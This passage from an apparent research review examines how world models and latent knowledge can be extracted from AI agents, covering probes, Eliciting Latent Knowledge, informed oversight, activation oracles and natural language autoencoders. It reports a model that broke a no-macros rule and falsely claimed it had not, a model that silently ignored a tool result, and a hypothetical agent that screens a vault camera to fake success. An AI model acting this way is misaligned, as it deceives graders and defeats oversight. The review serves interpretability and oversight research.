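Restricting the decoder to linear maps can also hide real representations. Small recurrent networks can store a sequence in onion-like layers, where the size of a number marks a symbol's position, and a linear map misses this. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that stores such a variable non-linearly, but most researchers have searched with linear methods and would probably have overlooked one. Even a linear map may learn part of the task itself, since Sutter and colleagues found that theirs sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the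 model solved the task. They admit that they can't formally justify their intuition in favour of linear maps, and they advise deciding case by case.

Linear maps are a sensible default because a linear decoder can compute little on its own. A researcher who needs a more flexible map should show that it works on types of input it was not trained on.

### Do intervention tests assume what they should prove?

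Richens and colleagues warn that interventions risk circularity, based on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that adapt to changes in their environment. A researcher who edits the encoded success rate of the ice and expects the maze robot to change its route is expecting it to do well in an altered world. By the theorem, an agent that does well under enough such changes must have a causal model, so assuming that the robot will respond consistently is almost the same as assuming that it has one.

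This is correct if the researcher assumes the consistency instead of measuring it. Measuring it is no more circular than any other experiment, because the robot might ignore the edit. Many edits fail, and in the difficult Sokoban puzzles, edits to the agent's own planned steps worked only 7% of the time. Richens and Everitt's theorem even supports the measured test, since it implies that an agent that passes enough such tests has a causal model.

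The procedure that Sutter and colleagues studied is circular, because researchers train φ until the network responds to edits as the algorithm predicts and then cite those responses as evidence. Researchers can avoid this by finding the encoding without using any edits and only then testing whether edits work. They found Othello-GPT's board encoding this way, by training probes on board positions.

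Interventions can provide good evidence that the robot has a world model but only weak evidence that it lacks one, because a test can fail even when the model exists. The robot may have an accurate model and plan badly, or the edit may have produced activations that never occur naturally.

### Beliefs that fit any behaviour

A decoder that uses only an agent's choices can also add a model of its own. Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem, the best known on inferring beliefs from choices, assumes that an agent can rank all possible actions and that its rankings satisfy certain axioms of rationality, such as consistency. The agent then always prefers the action with the highest expected value under some set of probabilities and some scale of values. For example, if a robot prefers a bet on the ice holding to a lottery ticket that wins 70% of the time, but prefers a ticket that wins 90% of the time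 to that bet, its probability that the ice will hold is between 0.7 and 0.9.

Richens and colleagues object that such a fit doesn't show what the agent has learned about the real environment. They point out that an observer may be able to assign beliefs and values even to a policy that picks every action with equal probability. In the maze, the observer could suppose that the robot believes all four moves have the same effect, or that it doesn't care where it ends up. Random moves are then as good as any others, so the robot counts as perfectly rational, even though it doesn't need to learn a world model to move at random.

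The example is a slightly unfair criticism of Savage's theorem. One of his axioms requires the agent to prefer some outcomes to others, which excludes the indifferent robot, and a robot that tosses a coin doesn't reveal a consistent ranking of actions. But the example is a good warning about fitting models to behaviour in general, including with the extraction algorithm of Richens and colleagues.

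Suppose a robot tosses a coin to decide each bet about ten attempts on the ice. Its probabilities of betting on "more than k" add up to 5.5 over the eleven thresholds, so Nayebi's version of the algorithm estimates a probability of (5.5 − 0.5)/10 = 0.5. The estimate is the same for each of the six possible next squares, so the six probabilities add up to 3 instead of 1. The algorithm therefore returns a world model for a robot that has none. The theorem avoids this problem only by requiring the agent to succeed in the real environment, which the robot can't do well enough by tossing a coin.

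Savage's theorem has no such requirement, so a robot that is certain the ice always holds can satisfy all of his axioms. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what the robot believes. They can guard against an empty fit by estimating the beliefs from half of the robot's choices and using them to predict the other half. For the coin-tossing robot, the predictions would be no better than chance. But someone who wants to know how the ice behaves also has to compare the fitted beliefs with the results of real attempts.

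### The same decoder without the agent

The safeguards so far each leave some way for the decoder to supply the predictions. A more general test is to fit the same decoder twice. One version has access to the agent's activations, value estimates or choices. The other has the same built-in knowledge, examples and computing time, but no agent. The researcher then compares their predictions for combinations of state and action that neither version saw during fitting:

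gain = accuracy with the agent − accuracy without the agent

An extracted predictor should count as evidence about the agent only if it predicts clearly better than a version made without the agent. For P-learning, that version is the starting guess.

Hewitt and colleagues developed a similar method, conditional probing, for language models:

Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, B is a baseline such as the word itself, φ(X) now stands for the network's activations, and 0 replaces them in the second probe. Both probes receive the baseline because a network might represent only what the baseline lacks. For example, it might record a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous. A probe on those activations alone would do worse than one on the word itself, even though the activations add useful information.

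When the aim is to find a predictor, the baseline should include the true current state. Otherwise, a network that only turns camera images into the robot's position could produce a large gain over the baseline by making the current state easier to decode, even if it contained nothing about the effects of the robot's actions.

In the chess case, Stockfish makes the same predictions whether it gets the position from the activations or directly from the board. The gain is zero, so the network correctly receives no credit under the criterion. But the gain would also be zero for a grandmaster-level network, because it could add nothing to Stockfish's predictions. A gain of zero therefore means that this decoder provides no evidence of a predictor, though the network may still contain one.

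Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to measure how much room there is. The floor is the best score possible from simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network receives. The network's share of the gap is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

To test a chess network, a researcher could replace Stockfish with a small decoder that isn't given the rules and is trained on only 1,000 examples of a position, a move and the result. Suppose the decoder predicts 40% of new results correctly from the position and move alone. With the activations of the network that plays at random, it should still get about 40%, since those activations only repeat the position. If it gets 85% with the activations of a strong network, and the ceiling is 100%, that network has supplied 45 of the 60 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or 75%.

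The floor and ceiling can change with the data. Garg trained networks to combine the results of several scientific studies, then tested them on data with a different mix of errors. The probe's score for one important quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data contained less information about that quantity. The floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09, so the probe's share of the range between floor and ceiling rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The lower score therefore isn't evidence that the networks had stopped representing the quantity properly. Garg also re-examined four well-known studies of language models, including one on Othello, against a floor computed from the input text. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

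The verbalizers that Li and colleagues tested fail this kind of comparison on a standard set of factual questions. The better of two methods averaged 64% with activations from the language model Llama 3. Llama 3 also averaged 64% when it read the original text without activations. With another language model, Ministral, reading the text worked better, 68% to 61%.

The algorithm of Richens and colleagues does well by this standard. They stress that it is the same for every agent and environment and that its only input is the policy. It contains some arithmetic about bets but no examples of transitions, so if its output matches the real environment, the knowledge must have come from the agent. In contrast, researchers fit a probe to a particular agent with labelled examples, and Richens and colleagues note that this can make it unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or both.

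A gain shows that the agent supplied something useful, but not necessarily a forecast. For example, a chess network might represent which pieces are under attack, and the decoder could use this to learn more quickly which moves are captures. Researchers would still need to edit the activations to find out whether the agent itself uses them to predict a move's consequences.

The size of the gain also depends on how much data the observer has. If the true success rate on the ice is 0.8, an observer who estimates it from only three attempts will be off by about 0.2 on average. An agent that has crossed thousands of times could provide a much better estimate. But if its developers kept recordings of those crossings, they could train a predictor on them directly, and would have little reason to extract whatever model of the ice the agent might contain, even a good one.

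## Getting answers about outcomes from an agent or its decoded model

An extracted transition function gives the outcomes of an action in a given state, such as how often going east from B leads to C. People usually want to know things like whether a plan will work or what it might damage. Agents built on language models seem to offer a shortcut, because anyone can ask them in plain words what an action will cause.

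### Asking the agent

A language-model agent begins as a predictor of text. Developers train a network to predict the next word across a huge collection of writing, much of it about actions and their results. They then reward the network for completing tasks such as repairing a program. To get a forecast, a user gives it a description d of the environment, the history h of actions and observations so far, and a proposed action a. The language model then writes a likely next observation:

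ô ~ p(o | d, h, a)

*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) uses this definition and notes that an observation may reveal only part of what changed. For example, deleting a file often prints nothing, so a model can correctly predict the empty output without representing that the file is gone.

Some developers now train language models specifically to make such forecasts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes one that covers seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones. In one example, an agent runs a Python script, and the model must predict from the array sizes that the computer will run out of memory. Longer plans are harder to forecast because errors compound. A model that gets each observation right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets a whole 20-step plan right only 36% of the time. *From Word to World* (2025) therefore trains and tests models for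 consistency over many steps as well as for accuracy on the next one.

An agent could use such a model to check a command before running it. Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026), in *False Prophets*, tested this use with terminal scripts that they had designed to cause wrong predictions. In some categories, the models they tested failed up to 95% of the time. Ordinary commands are much easier than these scripts, but the causes of the failures are general:

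- The model may not know how the computer is set up. In one case, it assumed that a setting pointed to the project's folder. The setting didn't exist on the real computer, so a clean-up command would have deleted system files.
- The result may depend on chance, while the model predicts a single outcome.
- Nobody can predict how long an arbitrary program will run without, in some cases, running it.

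In the ice example, a model that always predicts "the robot reaches C" is right 80% of the time, but an overseer who relies on it never learns from it that the robot could slide to E. Asking the model repeatedly helps only if about a fifth of its answers predict the slide.

The missing knowledge is easier to supply. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic environment may be too large for one prompt, so a fixed description can omit the evidence that decides the outcome. A model that could search the files before answering might find that evidence.

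Language models also get simple forecasts wrong when the prompt contains all the evidence. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had Gemma-3-27B explain an animation script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by its first input, rounds down, and adds its second input, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 answers, Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the inputs a and b, it made this mistake only once in 30 answers, so its forecast had depended more on the names "max" and "min" than on the arithmetic.

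### Does learning to act improve the forecasts?

Training by reward can strengthen a false forecast. Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model and writes "the door is unlocked" before it pushes. The door is locked, but somebody inside hears the thump and opens it. The robot gets its point, and a policy-gradient update makes both the push and the false sentence more likely. Over many doors, true forecasts should lead to better choices and more reward, but only if the robot's choices depend on what it writes.

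Developers can also train the forecasts directly. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), training on records of interaction can improve a language model's predictions beyond what it learned from general text. *WMLLM* (2026) makes an agent predict the consequences of each candidate solution before acting, and includes the prediction error in its training signal. Both methods score the prediction itself. Ordinary training by reward doesn't, so an agent's skill at acting is weak evidence that its stated forecasts are accurate.

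To forecast its own success, an agent must also predict what it will do later. Karvonen and colleagues tested a related ability by showing a language model one of its own conversations and asking whether a particular change to the prompt would change its behaviour. They got the correct answers by running the altered prompts many times. After training on such questions, two Qwen models answered them much better, about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model that saw only the same conversation.

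Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on questions about themselves and about each other to test whether they were using inside information. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as accurately as the other predicted its own. For these two small models, at least, asking the agent about itself had no advantage over asking another model trained on questions about it.

### Answers that don't match the action

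An agent may act on one estimate and state another. For the maze robot, the dry passage is faster on average when the ice holds less than 50% of the time. If the robot says that the ice holds 30% of the time but crosses it anyway, it can't have based its choice on that figure. An overseer can look for mismatches like this by changing the length of the passage and comparing the robot's choices with its answers.

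A network may compute more than its answers show. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author, using 32 different wordings. They then replaced the text with another model's written descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations as it read that text. For almost every wording, Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions than from the text. Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so stronger models may have less of this hidden knowledge, at least about these three attributes.

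The wording of a question can affect a model's answer as much as what the model knows. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models on facts about invented people. The models answered open questions with over 80% accuracy, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions of the same questions.

Agents can also misreport what has already happened. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a test in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to solve a simple sum with a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An analysis of its internal features suggested that it had worked out the sum before using the tool and relied mainly on its own answer.

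In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro even though its instructions prohibited macros, and added a line to its script stating that it had used none. Descriptions of its activations mentioned misleading a grader. If these descriptions are right, the network represented the truth while its output stated the opposite, and asking better questions would not have been enough to get a true answer.

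### A vault, a camera and a thief

Christiano and colleagues made this problem precise in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system operates a vault that protects a diamond. Its predictor takes a sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a search picks the actions with the best-looking forecast. A thief might take the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place, so the forecast would look good. To make that forecast, the predictor probably has to represent the thief and the screen somewhere in its activations. The aim is to extract this latent knowledge.

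"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" proposes training a reporter, another network that receives the predictor's activations and a question such as "Is the diamond still there?" and returns an answer. People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge. The reporter could learn to translate the predictor's knowledge into human terms, but it could also learn to give the answer a person would believe after watching the video.

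| What happens | What the camera shows | Translating reporter | Reporter that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts up a screen | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people label only the cases they judge correctly, neither reporter makes any mistakes, so the labels don't favour the translator. If people also label cases in which the screen misleads them, the imitator fits the labels better. With 100 such cases among 10,000 labels, the translator appears to make 100 mistakes and the imitator none. Testing on held-out labelled cases doesn't help, because their labels have the same flaw.

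Something other than the labels therefore has to favour the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider several possibilities and look for a way each could fail:

- Training could favour simpler reporters. But an imitator needs only a model of how people reason, which doesn't grow with the predictor. A translator for a very large predictor may be more complicated than that.
- Training could favour faster reporters, since an imitator has to work through a person's reasoning. But translation may be slow too, if the predictor's concepts are very different from ours.
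- People could use AI assistants to label harder cases. This catches more tampering, but the predictor may know of tampering that even people with assistants would miss.

These worst-case arguments show only that training could produce an imitator. In many practical cases, the translator may well be easier to learn.

Hubinger and colleagues explore how people could use a predictor without solving this problem. They treat the process that collects text from the internet as a language model's camera. A user can ask what a news site would publish after a certain event, but not directly whether the event took place, since the article could be wrong or fake. This is enough for some purposes, but they agree that using the predictor directly for planning would probably require access to its latent knowledge.

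### When the model lacks the concept

Even a perfect translator cannot extract a quantity that the world model does not contain. A model can lack the quantity a person asks about even if it predicts every state correctly in its own variables.

Sometimes a correct model is enough to determine the answer, but finding it takes computing time. For example, no single entry of the transition function shows whether a Sokoban puzzle is still solvable. The observer has to search through sequences of pushes until one solves the puzzle or none remain.

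In other cases, the model leaves out something the question depends on. Suppose a cleaning robot records only whether it can drive across a floor. It then treats a dry floor and a wet one with a rubber mat as the same state. If the floor is dry in 70% of the situations the robot records as "passable", that record alone supports only a 0.7 probability that the floor is dry. In general, we can answer a question with certainty from a model only if all the situations it treats as the same have the same answer. Value equivalence allows an agent to drop many distinctions like the one between dry and wet floors.

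The hardest cases involve concepts with unclear boundaries. A very capable predictor might describe the vault in terms of physics that people don't know, without any variable for "the diamond". A translator would have to work out which arrangements of the predictor's variables people would call a diamond. If a machine took the diamond apart and rebuilt it atom by atom, people would disagree about whether it was the same diamond, so there would be no correct label to train on. Christiano and colleagues concentrate on clearer cases, in which somebody has stolen the diamond, and these are also the cases an overseer would most urgently want to know about.

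### When there is no belief to report

Eliciting latent knowledge assumes that the agent has the knowledge. An agent that runs on heuristics may have none about the outcome. For example, the delivery robot with two numbers prefers pushing doors to ringing the bell. If someone trains a reporter on its activations to answer "Will the door open?", the reporter may learn to say yes whenever the robot prefers to push. The answer might often be correct, but the robot would have supplied only its preference, and the reporter would have added the link between that preference and the door opening.

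The same thing could happen in the vault. Suppose developers reward an agent whenever the camera shows the diamond, and it learns by trial and error to put a screen in front of the camera. It could learn this without representing a thief or a missing diamond. Even an honest reporter would then find nothing alarming to report. The evidence would be in the training records, which show the agent's actions and rewards. An overseer would learn more by inspecting the room than by reading the agent's activations.

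A network may also be able to work something out but not have done so. Gemma rarely got the function's range wrong when the inputs had neutral names, so it could evidently avoid the mistake. With the names "max" and "min", it may have computed the right range and then discarded it, as Leela's network sometimes does with good moves, or it may never have computed it. A reporter could recover the correct range only in the first case. In the second, we would need to make the network do the calculation, for example by having it go through the function line by line.

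A reporter should therefore be able to answer that the agent has no information about an outcome. Training it to do this is hard because people would need to know which outcomes the agent has no information about. A partial check is to ask about outcomes the agent could not have learned about and see whether the reporter still answers confidently.

### Informed oversight

Christiano described this problem earlier, in the 2016 essay *The informed oversight problem*, while considering how to train agents safely. An overseer who rewards an agent for good actions may fail to recognize a bad one, even if the overseer is more intelligent than the agent. For example, an agent can plagiarize a story from an obscure book, and an overseer who hasn't read the book will reward the story as original.

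In a revised version from 2019, Christiano argued that an overseer can reward an agent adequately if the overseer knows everything the agent knows. Even a generally intelligent overseer may not meet this condition, because the agent may have learned a relevant fact that the overseer lacks. His proposals include letting the overseer examine the agent's internal workings and having the agent produce extra information to help the overseer judge its action. The overseer could also be a person working with many copies of an earlier, weaker agent, so that oversight improves as the agents do.

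A predictor extracted from a finished agent needs to work only on that agent. Informed oversight is more demanding because the overseer needs access to the agent's knowledge throughout training, while the agent keeps changing. A decoder fitted earlier in training may misread later activations. If the rewards also depend on the decoder's output, training may favour activations that the decoder misreads.

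Heuristics fit this scheme better than they fit the vault example. All the delivery robot has learned about doors is that pushing has earned more reward than ringing. Developers who kept records of its attempts know this too, and they also know the success rates, which the robot never stored. But for a large network with thousands of unidentified habits, they would first have to work out which part of its training produced the action they are judging.

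### Training a language model to read activations

Researchers have begun to build general-purpose reporters. LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, is a method for training verbalizers to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues trained such models, which they call activation oracles, on a wider range of questions. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it will read. Its prompt contains placeholder symbols followed by a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one of the other model's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder, scaled to the same size:

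h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖

The oracles' training set had about a million examples. Some were questions about instructions a model had received, others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to give the words just before or after the point where the activations came from.

The most interesting tests used information that appeared nowhere in the text. In one, 20 copies of a language model had each been trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On facts about invented people, the oracles averaged about 14% accuracy across three open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles were trained only on activations from the original models, so they had not learned the secrets in training. But they often guessed wrong without expressing any doubt.

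Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, asked questions closer to the ones an overseer would have. The results were mostly poor:

- The oracle could hardly tell which of two answers a model was about to give. It scored 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.
- When a model was about to solve an arithmetic problem, the oracle kept predicting "10" and "12", even when the answer was −8369.
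- In 54 cases, the researchers compared activations from identical words, once after a complete problem and once after a problem with missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 cases.

The researchers suspect that many apparent successes come from "text inversion", in which the oracle reconstructs the nearby text from the activations and answers from that. An overseer who already has the text learns nothing from such an answer. However, when the researchers nudged a model slightly toward talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the model's text.

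The wording of the question matters here too. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) kept the activations fixed and varied only the question. "What answer is this model going to give?" got the right result in 2 of 16 cases, and "Is the model going to say walk or drive?" got it in 11. An overseer who had asked only the open question would have concluded that the information was missing from the activations.

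### Better oracles and new blind spots

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, attribute part of the vagueness to the LatentQA training questions, many of which probably can't be answered from the activations. They replace these with questions written by another language model, which splits a chain of reasoning in two and asks about the second half. Each question should be hard to answer from the text of the first half but plausible to answer from its activations. The new questions, together with activations from more layers and other changes, raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invent details.

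Asking the same question repeatedly helps filter out made-up answers. On the secret-word test, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% of the accepted answers were right, but about four fifths of the cases had no accepted answer.

Training an oracle on the agent it is meant to read can make it worse at reading that agent. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained oracles on models with secret words, expecting each oracle to specialize in its own model. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model, which had no secret, recovered the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different secret recovered it 71% of the time, and those trained on a model with the same secret only 35%. A probe could still find the word in the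 oracle's activations, so the oracle had received the information but failed to put it into words. This is an example of a reporter that learns something other than translation, although for a different reason than in the vault example.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to stop questions from suggesting their own answers. One model turns a network's activation into text without access to the question, and another answers from that text alone. But the first model learns by reconstructing the network's input, so the method seems best suited to recovering that input, which an overseer usually knows already.

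### Explanations without labelled answers

All these oracles need questions with known answers for training. Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, avoid this. One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation h in words. Another, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to recreate the activation, producing ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train both to make the reconstruction as close as possible, and measure success as

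1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

They also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activations mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference between them to Claude's activations. Claude finished the rhyme to match the edit about half the time. This is evidence of a plan that the researchers could read and alter, like the box routes in Sokoban.

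Natural language autoencoders can help uncover a model's hidden motives. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated investigator tried to find the secret motivation that developers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. It succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it.

However, a description can be good for reconstruction and still be false. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that the training rewards text that identifies an activation, whether or not it describes the activation correctly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results support this. Their autoencoder sometimes named a Korean king who did not appear in a text about Korean history. Deleting false but related claims like this one made the reconstruction worse than deleting unrelated ones did,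 so the false claims were helping the reconstruction. Rewording a description or translating it into French hardly affected the reconstruction, which suggests that the text doesn't contain a secret code, but doesn't show that its claims are true.

Bazzani and Mossing reduced the number of false claims by briefly rewarding accurate ones at the end of training. Rewarding them throughout training made the descriptions vague instead. They also found that after the first fifth of training, reconstruction kept improving while the descriptions became less informative about how Qwen3-8B solved mathematics problems.

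### Reading activations to answer "what if"

Most questions about outcomes are about what would happen if something were different. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that read activations help answer such questions about a model's behaviour, rather than its environment. They collected unexpected behaviours, such as Gemma's mistake about the function, and edited the prompts to find out what caused them. Opus 4.8 then judged whether a given edit would change the behaviour, using either the conversation alone or the conversation and one of three tools: an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder, or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into labelled features.

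None of the tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions, even after an automated search for better ways to use them. They didn't help two other language models in the same role either. The autoencoder's descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but described the first as causing the second for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

The tools may be missing information that an activation contains. But an activation from a single run may also lack that information, just as the maze robot's activations during one bet need not contain the success rate of the ice. What a network would do with a different prompt may depend on weights that play no part in the current run. Hao's *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers* proposes a tool that would describe in words how a network gets from the activations in one layer to those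 in a later one. Such a description could in principle cover what an agent computes about actions it doesn't take, if it computes anything about them.
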